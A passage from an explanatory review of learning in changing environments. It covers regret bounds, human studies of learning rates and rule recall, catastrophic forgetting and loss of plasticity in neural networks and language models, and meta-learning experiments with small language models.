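A program can also use several learning rates at once. *Non-stationary Projection-free Online Learning with Dynamic and Adaptive Regret Guarantees* (2023) runs several copies of a learning algorithm, each with its own rate, and uses another algorithm to combine their answers. A combining algorithm typically gives more weight to copies that have made smaller errors. Wilson and colleagues similarly combine delta rules, but they set the weights with an approximation to Bayes' rule. In their example with one slow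 and one fast rule, the weight shifts abruptly to the fast rule at the jump and returns to the slow one as the estimate settles. In their calculations, going from one rate to two brought the biggest improvement.

Other programs deal with change by starting afresh. *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (2021) restarts a program that learns from the rewards of its own choices, and uses a second algorithm to schedule the restarts when the amount of change is unknown. This method did particularly well in tests with abrupt changes. Suk and Kpotufe (2025), in *An Efficient Variant of One-Class SVM with Lifelong Online Learning Guarantees*, run copies of an outlier detector that restart at different frequencies, with each frequency double the last, and add a change detector. They prove that the combination does nearly as well as an outlier detector restarted at the true change points.

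Guarantees for programs of this kind often concern dynamic regret:

dynamic regret = the learner's total loss − the total loss of a comparison sequence

The comparison sequence is a list of answers, one for each step, that may change any number of times. Ordinary regret compares the learner with the best single answer. If the share's price averaged $10 for half the time and $20 for the other half, that answer would be around $15, which is a poor standard. Dynamic regret can instead compare the learner with a sequence that is $10 before the jump and $20 after it.

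A learner cannot keep up with a sequence that jumps around at every step, so the guarantee weakens as the sequence's path length grows. The path length is the total distance that the sequence's answers move, which is $10 in the share example. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives formulas for the limit on regret with and without a rate tuned to the path length. Suppose there are 10,000 steps, the answers lie between 0 and 1, the path length is 100, and the loss never changes by more than the answer does. Without tuning, the limit on regret is 10,100, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 10,000 here. With tuning, the limit is about 1,400, or 0.14 per step. Running several rates is useful because nobody knows the path length in advance.

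A limit on the total does not show how quickly the learner recovers from any particular change, because a long stretch of good predictions can make up for a bad month. *Efficient Methods for Non-stationary Online Learning* (2023) considers adaptive regret alongside dynamic regret. Adaptive regret addresses this problem by comparing the learner with the best fixed answer for every interval, including that bad month. Researchers have not established how adaptive and dynamic regret are related in general.

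### How people set the rate

Wilson and colleagues fitted several rules to the predictions of 30 people who tried to guess the next number in a series ranging from 0 to 300. The noise had a standard deviation of 5 or 10, and the average jumped about every 13 numbers, usually by much more than the noise. A mixture of three fixed rates (0.96, 0.82 and 0.52) described the guesses best, slightly better than a single rate that adjusted after each number. When the researchers allowed only one fixed rate, the best fit averaged 0.88. That is about right for this task, though it looks like gross overreaction. By the squared-error arithmetic used for the share, the best fixed rate is about 0.88 with the larger noise and 0.96 with the smaller.

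Foucault and Meyniel (2024), in *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*, measured the learning rate directly, without fitting a model. Their 96 participants moved a slider to show their current estimate while a new observation appeared every 1.5 seconds. They divided each movement by the preceding error to get the learning rate for that observation.

In one task, participants estimated the position of a hidden person from where snowballs landed. Their learning rate rose to almost 1 at the first snowball after the person moved, then quickly fell. In a second task, they estimated the proportion of blue on a hidden wheel from a series of blue and yellow results. Their learning rate rose less sharply after a change and was still above its usual level at the eighth result. In both tasks, the average learning rate closely followed that of an ideal Bayesian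 learner (correlation of 0.99).

The difference between the tasks makes sense because one snowball in an unexpected place can reveal a change, while one blue result reveals very little. In the snowball task, the learning rate should therefore depend mainly on Ω. In the colour task, the learner has to become gradually less sure of the old proportion and learn faster for a while. Statistical analysis confirmed that the probability of a change mattered more for snowballs and prior uncertainty more for colours.

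Foucault and Meyniel mainly studied how the learning rate rises and falls around a change, whereas system neglect shows up when researchers compare environments with different levels of noise and rates of change. The findings seem to conflict, but both can be true because a person can learn faster at the right moments and still learn too fast or too slowly overall. Foucault and Meyniel's participants were also told in detail how the observations were generated, which real forecasters rarely know.

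People also seem to take account of how an environment changes. In *Environmental dynamics shape human learning*, Foucault, Weber and Hunt compared how people learn an average that jumps with how they learn one that follows a random walk, drifting at every step. Participants used a much higher learning rate after large errors than after small ones when the average jumped, but treated large and small errors more alike when it drifted. The change-point rule and the Kalman gain differ in the same way.

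A reviewer for the journal eLife raised a problem with this interpretation. After the smallest errors, participants left their prediction unchanged about 80% of the time under jumps and 60% under drift. Averaging these learning rates of zero with the others could produce a curve that rises with the size of the error, even if people used a fixed rate whenever they changed their prediction. Foucault, Weber and Hunt have promised to test this. Inertia alone wouldn't explain why people left their prediction unchanged more often under jumps, but that could be a simple habit of ignoring small errors rather than anything close to Bayesian inference.

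The task is harder when the boundary between categories moves, because the learner has to adjust a rule rather than a single number. Wismer had people sort bars by height into two overlapping categories. In one experiment, the categories were equally common at first, and then one became three times as common as the other. The heights within each category stayed the same, but the best boundary moved because a bar of ambiguous height was now more likely to belong to the more common category. If the two averages are one standard deviation apart, the boundary should move by 1.1 standard deviations. A single bar gives little evidence of how common its category has become, so even an ideal learner would need many bars to adjust.

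Wismer's other experiments changed the rewards for correct answers or the categories themselves. The last two experiments compared categories that people can separate by a rule they can state with categories that require combining features in a way they cannot easily describe. Across the experiments, Wismer varied whether the change was abrupt or gradual and whether participants knew it was coming. Warning participants could help to distinguish people who have not inferred a change from those who cannot adapt to it.

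### Mistaking noise for volatility

Noise and volatility both make outcomes vary, but more volatility should raise the learning rate, while more noise should lower it. In most earlier experiments, people could easily tell the two apart because the screen displayed the noise level or because jumps were many times larger than the noise.

Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, made volatility harder to distinguish from noise. Seventy people chose repeatedly between two shapes, each of which brought a win and a loss of up to £1. In volatile blocks, the average amount switched between a low range (25–40p) and a high range (60–75p) every 9 to 15 trials. In stable blocks, it stayed constant. Individual amounts varied around the average with a standard deviation of either 5p (low noise) or 35p (high noise). A stable block with high noise therefore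 covered much the same range as a volatile block with low noise, and participants could tell them apart only by the order of the amounts. Nobody told the participants that volatility and noise varied.

Participants correctly used a higher learning rate when volatility was high, but noise had no consistent effect on the rate. In stable blocks, more noise raised the learning rate, so people were responding to random variation they should have ignored. A Bayesian model given the same amounts raised its learning rate with volatility and lowered it with noise.

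Pulcu and Browning then tried degrading the model to make it choose as people did. This worked when they made it distinguish fewer levels of volatility and noise, with a larger reduction for noise, but not when they removed its ability to track noise altogether. The degraded model often classified noisy trials as volatile. If participants did the same, their reactions were sensible given that mistaken belief.

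Pulcu and Browning acknowledge that the argument is partly circular, because they tuned the degraded model to the choices it was supposed to explain. Participants' pupil size, which they did not use in the tuning, offers a separate check. Pupils were larger when the degraded model estimated high volatility or low noise, as expected if pupil size reflects how much people are updating. The degraded model's noise estimates also explained some variation in pupil size that the intact model's did not, though this result was only just significant (p = 0.04).

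The urn experiments also found overreaction in noisy, stable environments, even though participants could see the noise level on the screen. Misjudging the noise therefore cannot fully explain the overreaction there. But both lines of research suggest that people in noisy environments are often too ready to abandon a good estimate.

### When inflexibility is a correct inference

A long stable period is evidence that the environment rarely changes. Someone who has drawn that conclusion should need more evidence to abandon an old rule, so some inflexibility after long practice may reflect good reasoning.

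Suppose a learner starts with a uniform prior, treating every change rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n steps without a change, the expected change rate is 1/(n + 2) by Bayes' rule, so the odds against a change at the next step are n + 1 to 1. The learner then sees several surprises in a row. If each is nine times as likely after a change as before it, two surprises multiply the odds of a change by 81, and three by 729. The table shows how many surprises it takes to make a change more likely than not, both for these and for weaker surprises that are only 1.5 times as likely after a change.

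| Stable steps | Odds against a change | Clear surprises needed (9×) | Weak surprises needed (1.5×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 to 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 200 | 201 to 1 | 3 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 10,001 to 1 | 5 | 23 |

This simplified calculation assumes that any change came just before the first surprise. If a change can also come between surprises, as in the urn calculations, the figures for clear surprises stay at 2, 3 and 5, and those for weak surprises fall to 4, 11 and 21.

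So a rational learner does become less flexible as a stable period lengthens, but only slowly. Making the period 20 times as long, from 10 steps to 200, adds just one to the number of clear surprises it needs before it changes its mind. Moens and Zénon (2019), in *Learning and forgetting using reinforced Bayesian change detection*, point out that a learner who weights every result equally won't expect failure until failures outnumber successes. That takes 11 failures after 10 straight successes, and 201 after 200. The groups in Lejarraga and colleagues' experiment were more like this second learner.

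Moens and Zénon built a model that learns how much to forget. At each step, it mixes its previous belief, with weight w, and its initial naive belief, with weight 1 − w. Its memory is about 1/(1 − w) observations long, which is 10 observations when w is 0.9 and 100 when w is 0.99. The model raises w while the environment looks stable. A further level controls how readily it revises its estimate of that stability.

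Four simulated learners with different starting assumptions received either 100 or 900 observations that varied around 3. In one experiment, the average then dropped permanently to −3. In the other, a single observation of −3 appeared and the old average continued. After the permanent drop, the best learner was one that expected stability but quickly gave up that expectation when the evidence contradicted it. Learners that held on to the expectation adapted badly, especially after the longer training. After the single outlier, the best learner was one that expected stability and kept expecting it, because the more flexible one discarded earlier learning that was still useful.

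The simulations show that learning about stability can produce inflexibility, and that this inflexibility helps if the surprise turns out to be a fluke. They do not show that people or animals become inflexible for this reason. The paper's abstract refers to fitting the model to real data, but the 64 "subjects" in the fitting test were also simulated. Moens and Zénon also chose extreme cases for the four learners.

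It's also doubtful that the most rigid learners were reasoning correctly. Moens and Zénon report that a version without the top level soon becomes so overconfident about stability that it ignores observations that contradict it. They added the top level to prevent this, and a learner that almost never revises its view of stability behaves much like the version without it. By contrast, the uniform-prior learner abandons its earlier estimate after three clear surprises, even if they follow 200 stable steps. Stronger assumptions would delay it further, and with a suitable prior almost any delay can be made to look rational. The explanation is therefore hard to test unless researchers measure beforehand what people believe about the change rate.

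This explanation fits some kinds of inflexibility better than others. In games with repeated choices, people have to work out from wins and losses whether the odds have changed, so caution after a stable period is reasonable. The bridge players knew that the rules had changed and still played worse than before, which no belief about the rate of change can explain. Such a belief also can't explain why chess experts missed a shorter win, since nothing had changed and the researchers had asked them to look for one. The accountants did worse when extra help brought an old rule to mind, which suggests interference from memory rather than a belief that tax law is stable.

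Warning people of a change, as in Wismer's experiments, tests this more directly. If people adapt at once after being told that the environment has changed, their earlier delay probably came from doubting that it had. Any delay that remains must have another cause, such as the time it takes to learn the new conditions or a habit that persists even though the person knows they have changed.

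## Learning new conditions without losing old skills or the ability to learn

Even a learner that notices a change at once and adjusts at the right speed may overwrite what it knew about the old conditions. This is a problem if those conditions return.

Suppose a program forecasts defaults per hundred loans by adding two weights. One is a shared weight used in every forecast, and the other is a normal-times weight when unemployment is low or a recession weight when it is high. All three weights start at zero, and each update splits the correction equally between the two weights in use. In normal times 4 loans in a hundred default, so the shared and normal-times weights both settle at 2. A recession then raises defaults to 20. The program at first forecasts 2, and training closes the gap of 18 by adding 9 to the shared weight and 9 to the recession weight.

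The recession forecast is now right. But the forecast for normal times also uses the shared weight, so it has risen from 4 to 13, even though the program was given no new cases from normal times.

| Training | Shared weight | Normal-times weight | Recession weight | Forecast for normal times | Forecast for a recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Then the recession | 11 | 2 | 9 | 13 | 20 |
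| Then the recession, replaying old cases | 8 | −4 | 12 | 4 | 20 |
| Then the recession, protecting the shared weight | 2 | 2 | 18 | 4 | 20 |

The last two rows show that some weights work in both regimes. Ordinary training misses them because, during the recession, it minimises error only on recession cases. The lender will then turn away sound borrowers when the economy recovers. *Computational models of adaptive behavior and prefrontal cortex* points out that erasing old lessons does a great deal of harm if some old situations return, and little otherwise.

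Catastrophic forgetting is a network's loss of old skills when it trains on new material. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with 2 million weights on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. Under ordinary training, the model's accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed as it learned later ones.

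### Three ways to keep an old skill

The most direct remedy is to replay old cases alongside new ones. The program stores some of the old cases and, at each update, minimises

total loss = loss on new cases + λ × loss on old cases

where λ sets how much the old cases count. In the lender's example, the shared weight then rises by 6 and the normal-times weight falls by 6, so the forecast for normal times stays at 4.

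When developers don't have the old cases, a language model can generate substitutes. Before each new task, Marek and colleagues froze a copy of their model and had it produce examples of the earlier tasks. Adding these to the training data eliminated forgetting in the four-task test. With ordinary text, the best method was to penalise any change in the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word. The extra computation was moderate, since by default each update used one replayed sequence for every four new ones.

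Replay works less well if the model has little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues took two models with 6 million weights each and trained them further on Spanish. The model previously trained on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. The one previously trained on 17,000 tokens per weight got worse in English whenever it improved in Spanish. This limit may matter in practice, because developers who want small, cheap models often train them for a very long time.

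Self-generated replay may also deteriorate if developers repeat it many times. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes how generative models can degrade when they learn from generated data. Most of Marek and colleagues' experiments involved a single new task, so they provide little evidence of how replay would perform in a tenth or hundredth round.

For judgement, the more basic problem is that replay also preserves outdated answers. If the lender's program had no unemployment figure, replaying as many old cases as new ones would make it forecast 12, which is wrong in both regimes.

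Protecting important weights requires no old cases. The program stores the old value of each weight and a score for how much the old skill depends on it. Each update then adds a penalty for moving important weights:

penalty = strength × sum of (importance × change in weight²)

The recession weight isn't used in forecasts for normal times, so it can take the whole correction of 18 while the shared weight stays at 2. The method stores about two numbers per weight. Because it scores weights one by one, it also discourages some harmless changes. Replay moved the shared and normal-times weights by 6 in opposite directions, which left their sum unchanged, but a penalty on each weight would discourage both moves. As more regimes accumulate, fewer weights are free to change.

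The third remedy is to keep separate components for separate regimes, such as one formula for normal times and another for recessions. The program updates only the component in use, so the others stay intact. Storage grows with the number of regimes, and unless the components share something, each new one has to learn from scratch. A person or the program also has to choose the right component, which is hard if the current regime can't be observed directly.

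LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular compromise for language models, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Removing the addition restores the original model, but freezing the weights does not guarantee the old behaviour while the addition is in use. When Marek and colleagues trained a model with 205 million weights on mathematical text, LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more.

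### Forgetting in larger models

Most research on these remedies used small networks that started from random weights. Large models start with broad training, which seems to reduce forgetting. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) makes this claim about models that control robots, and notes that earlier studies of language models found that such training reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) covers how language models can forget during further general training, fine-tuning for particular tasks, and alignment, in which developers train a model to behave as they intend.

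Marek and colleagues tried replay on one model with more than a billion weights, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, while teaching it Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores on tests of science and general knowledge. Penalising changes in its predictions on replayed text almost entirely prevented this, whether the text came from the model itself or from another model's training data. Training it on the other model's data without the penalty made forgetting worse, perhaps because the model then had to learn that text as well.

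Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different parts of a language model in turn to find the weights in which forgetting occurs. Each token has its own output weights, which help determine how likely the model is to produce it. Han and colleagues found that forgetting was concentrated in the output weights of tokens that were rare in the new training material. Korean training text, for instance, may contain very few instances of some tokens the model needs for other languages.

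Their remedy changes one line of the optimiser, the procedure that calculates each update, and requires no old data. They tested it in eight settings, on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. In the seven where training was stable, it removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting without harming the new learning. Combined with replay, it removed 80% in one test. Repairing the affected weights after training recovered less than 5%, so developers have to prevent the damage during training. The remaining forgetting is substantial, and the remedy suits cases where the new material leaves out much of the vocabulary. It may therefore be less suitable for a lender, whose old and new applications probably use the same words.

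### When a network stops learning

A network that has forgotten an old task can relearn it if it is still able to learn. But that ability may also decline after long training, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) is the standard demonstration of this decline.

Dohare and colleagues trained networks to tell apart two kinds of image, such as cats and houses, then moved them on to another pair, and so on for thousands of pairs. Each task had 1,200 training images, which the networks went through 250 times, and 200 test images. The tasks did not get harder, and the networks were never tested on old pairs, so forgetting could not lower their scores. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple linear model or worse.

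In another test, a network started with five classes of images and was given five more at a time until there were 100, while it continued to train on the old ones. At first, it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, so its earlier learning was helping. After 40 classes it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

The most dramatic result came from a simulated ant-like robot that had to learn to walk while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. A standard learning program did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, partly because the robot meets different situations as its way of walking changes.

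Many of the networks' units (the simple elements that weights connect) had become inactive or duplicated one another, and in some experiments the weights had grown large. Keeping weights small helped in many tests. Dohare and colleagues also proposed continual backpropagation, which occasionally replaces a unit that contributes little. A unit's contribution is the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent updates. The new unit starts with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't immediately change the network's answers. Because its measured contribution also starts at zero, it is exempt from replacement for a while.

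In the test with 100 classes, this replaced about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 updates, which was enough to prevent the loss of plasticity. The method preserves a network's ability to learn but doesn't guarantee that the network keeps its old skills.

### Raising the learning rate again

A network that has already learned from one set of data may fit its training data perfectly and still do worse on new cases than a network that starts fresh. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, compare this problem with grokking, in which a network first memorises its training cases and only much later, often suddenly, learns a rule that works on new ones. They conjecture that in both situations the network has to rebuild its internal features, the combinations of cues it computes from the input, and that its updates are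 often too small to do so.

In a network, the learning rate determines how far each update moves the weights. The effect of a given movement depends on how large the weights already are. For many common optimisers,

effective learning rate = learning rate / overall size of the weights

If the weights double in size, the effective learning rate halves. A network whose weights grow during training may therefore become less able to change, even if its set learning rate stays the same.

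Lyle and colleagues tested the idea on addition modulo 117. They trained a network on a fifth of the 13,689 possible sums. Such networks typically memorised their training sums within about a thousand steps but did badly on the rest. Even after several hundred thousand steps at a low learning rate, raising the rate to 0.01 made the network generalise, but raising it to 0.001 did not.

The proposed procedure for a changing environment adds two operations to each update. The program rescales the weights to their original size, so that their growth cannot reduce the effective learning rate, and it monitors the loss with a change detector such as CUSUM. If the detector raises an alarm, the program resets the learning rate to a high value and then lowers it again, much as the change-point rule did after a jump in the share price.

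They tested this by training a network on part of an image collection for 70 passes, then on the whole collection for another 70. Without the procedure, training first on a small part of the data lowered the network's final accuracy. With it, the final accuracy was about the same whether the first part was 10%, 50% or all of the images. Leaving out either the rescaling or the detector made the results worse. But the later images came from the same collection as the earlier ones, so this test did not involve a change in P(y|x).

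In video games, where a program's situation and targets both change as it learns, repeatedly raising the rate helped in several but made learning unstable in others. Raising it only early in training and then keeping it low worked better, but this approach is of limited use if the environment may change later.

A high learning rate can also erase old skills. Marek and colleagues found that lower rates reduced forgetting but required many more updates, while replay allowed a high rate with little forgetting. It therefore seems sensible to combine replay with the procedure of Lyle and colleagues. Their image test could not establish whether replay is necessary, though, because the old images stayed in the training data throughout.

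### How people recognise a rule they have met before

People can avoid some relearning by recognising that earlier conditions have returned. Collins and Koechlin (2012), in *Reasoning, Learning, and Creativity*, tested this with 22 people. On each trial, one of three digits appeared and the participant pressed one of four buttons. For each digit, one button won a reward 90% of the time and the others 10% of the time. After 36 to 54 trials, the best buttons changed without warning, and nothing on the screen showed which buttons were now best.

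Each participant completed two sessions, one in which every change brought a new rule and another in which the same three rules kept returning in an unpredictable order. In both sessions, only about 2% of responses were correct immediately after a change, because people were still following the old rule. About 30 trials later, about 90% were correct. People tried other buttons in between, most often three or four trials after the change.

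Accuracy recovered faster when the rules were familiar. Participants' responses suggest that they recalled whole rules rather than the best button for each digit separately. In the first trials after a familiar rule returned, a reward for one digit made a correct response on the next trial more likely, even if the next digit was different. This happened much less when the rules were new.

A single reward can be very informative. Suppose a participant has ruled out one of the three rules and considers the other two equally likely. She presses the button that only one of them recommends and wins. A reward is nine times as likely under that rule, so the rule's probability rises from 50% to 90%, and she now has a good idea of the best buttons for the other two digits too. If the rule were completely new, she would still have to find those buttons.

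In the computer model that best matched the participants' choices, a person keeps track of three or four rules and estimates from cues and rewards how well each fits the current situation. If none seems reliable, the person builds a provisional rule from older ones in memory, then keeps it if it proves reliable or drops it if an existing rule turns out to fit. Models that learned only a single rule did not reproduce the faster recovery.

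Faster relearning alone, which psychologists call savings, would be weaker evidence that people infer which context they are in. In the standard experiment, which *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning* describes, a person or animal learns a response, unlearns it, and then learns it again more quickly. Savings could also come from processes that learn at different speeds, as the title suggests. If a slow process retains some of the original learning after a fast one has lost it, relearning will be quicker even if the learner does not recognise the earlier context. In one study of eye movements, savings disappeared when a block of ordinary trials came between unlearning and relearning.

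*The effects of probabilistic context inference on motor adaptation* shows that a model of context inference can account for savings, old responses that reappear without retraining, and the effects of cues. This makes context inference a plausible explanation for movement too, but doesn't rule out fast and slow learning. The button experiment, where a reward for one digit helped with another, is harder to explain by fast and slow learning.

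### People also confuse similar rules

Many researchers contrast neural networks that forget earlier tasks with people, who can learn tasks in sequence "with minimal disruption", according to *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) tested this contrast by giving people and networks the same task in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*.

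Holton and colleagues analysed 305 people and, for each person, trained a small network on the same sequence of trials. Learners placed six fictional plants on a circle, first at their summer location and then at their winter one. A fixed angle, such as 120° clockwise, separated the two locations. The learners then practised with six new plants, for which the angle was the same, 30° different or 180° different. Finally, they returned to the first six plants, but received no more feedback on winter locations.

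People and networks both did better at the start of the second task when its rule was similar to the first task's rule. But when they returned to the first task, both were also more likely to apply the second rule by mistake if the two rules differed by 30° than if they differed by 180°. The networks switched entirely to the second rule after the 30° difference and did not use it at all after the 180° difference. People varied more. Of the 80 people whose rules differed by 30°, 38 mainly used the second rule for the first task's plants, and 42 went back to the first rule.

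People who mixed up the rules did better on some other measures. Their accuracy fell by only 6 percentage points when they first met the new plants, compared with 21 for people who kept the rules apart. They were also better at placing a plant whose winter location they had never seen. But they were worse at remembering individual summer locations and which half of the experiment they had first met a plant in. Networks that started with larger weights behaved more like those who kept the rules apart.

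Participants who applied the new rule to the old plants may not have forgotten the old rule. Nobody told them whether the rule had changed for only the new plants or for the whole planet. A 30° difference can look like a correction to the old rule, while a 180° difference clearly calls for a separate one. Since participants got no feedback on winter locations at the end, the experiment also couldn't show how quickly they would have recovered the old rule. Still, *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* also found that partly similar tasks interfered with each other in both brains and networks.

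Holton and colleagues think the conflict between reusing old knowledge and preserving it is fundamental. Marek and colleagues think a network can avoid it with replay and enough spare capacity. Both may be right about the learners they studied, because the networks in the main comparison had no replay, and the participants had about 35 minutes and no night's sleep to consolidate what they had learned.

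### Whether animals can do what AI cannot

Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe (2025) argue in *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* that even small animal brains adapt more flexibly than the most advanced AI systems. They point out that animals often learn a new rule within a few trials, and that their performance tends to jump suddenly instead of improving gradually. Activity in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, changes abruptly at about the same time. When a response stops earning a reward, animals suppress it but can quickly take it up again if the reward returns. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, one or a few experiences can produce a lasting change in the connections between cells.

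Standard network training is much slower. Marek and colleagues, for example, used about 200,000 examples to teach Llama Verilog. But Durstewitz and colleagues note that laboratory animals rely on what they already know, and that researchers first train them on the elements of a task in stages. A fair comparison would therefore use a model with extensive earlier training. Such models can learn some new tasks from a few examples in their input, without any change to their weights, though Durstewitz and colleagues think the training data still limits this ability.

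Animals' flexibility is better established than the explanations for it. Durstewitz and colleagues suggest that brains operate close to tipping points, where a small change in a connection can reorganise activity, and that learning at many speeds helps them keep up with a changing world. Some recordings of brain activity are consistent with these ideas, but they don't show that copying the mechanisms would make AI more adaptable. The best-established method that AI has borrowed from the brain is replay, which is based on the way the hippocampus repeats earlier patterns of activity, notably during sleep.

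The claim that animals are ahead of AI rests on separate experiments on each, not on direct comparisons. *Structuring the World* similarly calls people's handling of different contexts "unparalleled by even today's advanced artificial intelligence algorithms", but cites other work for this instead of measuring it. The newest systems that Durstewitz and colleagues name, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o1, are no longer current.

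Later work with replay and modified optimisers has narrowed the gap in forgetting, at least for models that learn one new body of material. None of this work shows a model making a lasting change to its weights after one or two experiences while keeping its other skills, and this is the ability for which the animal evidence is most impressive. Durstewitz and colleagues propose testing AI on the tasks that neuroscientists use with animals. The button experiment would be a good candidate because it distinguishes a learner that recognises an old rule from one that only learns quickly.

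## Training on many environments to prepare for change

Change detectors, adjustable learning rates and replay help a learner cope with a change after it happens. A learner can also prepare in advance by training in many environments instead of one. It may then learn a fixed rule that relies only on what holds in every environment, or it may learn to adjust, using the first few cases in a new environment to work out what sort of environment it is.

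Suppose the lender whose employer cue was right 95% of the time before the change and 50% afterwards now trains her formula on records from many towns, half with a sound main employer and half with one in trouble. The debt cue is more reliable on average across these towns, so the formula relies on it and is right 80% of the time in every town. A program that also uses recent outcomes from the town where it is working can do better. If the employer cue is right twice in a row, the odds that the employer is sound rise from even to 3.6 to 1, which is enough to make that cue more reliable than the debt cue. With enough outcomes to identify which kind of town it is in, the program is right 95% of the time in sound towns and 80% in the others.

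### Randomised simulations

Robot developers often train their programs in simulation, which never quite matches reality. Domain randomisation addresses the mismatch by training a program across randomly altered simulations. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes the usual steps. Developers first build a simulator that is as close as possible to the real setting. In each training episode, they then randomly alter many aspects of the simulator, over a range wide enough to cover the conditions the robot might meet. They often then use the program in the real world without further training.

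In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) used the technique to train a network that locates objects in camera images. The network trained only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, yet it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, even when they were partly hidden or surrounded by distracting objects. A robot then used it to pick things up from a cluttered surface. Tobin and colleagues reasoned that, with enough variety in training, "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation". Because textures changed from one training image to the next, relying on them would have caused errors, while an object's shape remained useful.

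This is the fixed-rule result, and *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020) describes the technique's purpose as enforcing invariance. But developers sometimes give the program a memory, and the same training can then teach it to adjust. If the floor's friction differs in every episode, a walking robot without memory has to find a gait that is tolerable on any floor, while one with memory can detect that its foot has slipped and change its gait.

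### Learning to adjust

Meta-learning trains a model across many tasks so that it adapts quickly to the next one. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) tested how good this adaptation can get. Their networks predicted sequences of 256 zeros and ones. Each sequence was divided into segments with different probabilities of a 1, and the boundaries between segments were unmarked. Training adjusted the weights to reduce the average prediction error over a very large number of sequences. The weights then stayed fixed, so a network could respond to a change only through its memory of the current sequence.

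Memorising the probabilities in one sequence didn't help, because the next sequence had different ones. The same process generated all the sequences, and the predictor with the smallest average error applies Bayes' rule to that process. Minimising average error also made the lender's formula brittle, but here it teaches the model to adjust, because the training data includes the changes. Genewein and colleagues also prove that a model without memory cannot in general achieve this, however large it is.

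Researchers trained neural networks on sequences with patterns of change for which the exact Bayesian predictor is known. In one pattern, a 256-digit sequence has a 50% chance of a change at its midpoint. If it changes there, each half has a 50% chance of a change at its own midpoint, and so on. A change after the 128th digit therefore has a probability of 1 in 2, while a change after the 127th has a probability of 1 in 256. Networks of several designs came close to the exact predictor. When the changes came at regular intervals, the networks learned the schedule and did as well as a predictor that is told when each change happens.

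However, the networks had learned only one pattern of change. When Genewein and colleagues tested them on segments of random length, the networks that had fitted the training pattern best seemed to perform worst. All the networks also did worse on sequences longer than those in training.

### A key that may have stopped working

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) extended the idea from digits to simple language. They wrote text games in which the probability that a rule had changed was known exactly, and trained small language models only on these games.

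In each game, one to three obstacles block the exit of a room, and each has two tools beside it, such as a key and a hammer beside a locked chest. Normally the familiar tool, the key, works 80% of the time and the hammer never does. If the rule has changed, the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed attempt produces the same message, "nothing", in both cases, so one failure may just be bad luck. If v is the probability that the rule has changed, then after k failures of the key

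probability of a change = v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2ᵏ)

| Failures of the key | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule changed in 5% of games | 5% | 21% | 57% | 87% |
| Rule changed in 30% of games | 30% | 68% | 91% | 98% |

If p is the probability of a change and the player has one attempt left, the hammer wins with probability p and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − p), so the hammer is the better choice once p is above 0.44. A good player tries the key twice if the rule changes in 5% of games, but only once if it changes in 30%.

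The training data was 9 million games by a scripted player that was given v. The player switched tools with a probability equal to the probability of a change, so it did not always make the better choice. For the 5% rule, it tried the hammer 21% of the time after one failure and 57% after two. The trained models gave the hammer probabilities of 22% and 56%. For the 30% rule, they gave it 67% after one failure. The models had learned a separate tendency to switch for each rule, accurate to within two percentage points on average for rules that appeared often in training. For rules that appeared in only 900 games, each further failure had less effect on the models' probability of switching.

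The models learned the players' behaviour from the corpus, and that behaviour may not suit the environment. In some versions, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues replaced most of the players with one who kept trying the key until it had failed four times. The rules changed as often as before, but the models trained on these games switched about as rarely as the new mix of players did. So a model trained on a corpus full of changes can still be slow to switch if the people or programs recorded in it were.

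### What reinforcement learning could add

The researchers then applied reinforcement learning. The model made a group of attempts at the same problem, earning a reward of 1 for each attempt in which it left the room in time. Each update made the attempts that beat their group's average more likely. The model learned nothing from groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed.

Training on rewarded games made a model more likely to choose the key only where switching was the worse choice, even though the key had worked in most of those games. The table gives the probability of choosing the hammer.

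| Situation | Before | After | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% rule, one failure | 22% | 10% | Key |
| 5% rule, two failures | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| 30% rule, one failure | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

On new problems, reinforcement learning closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible player. The models' choices no longer matched the probability of a change, because training rewarded winning rather than calibration.

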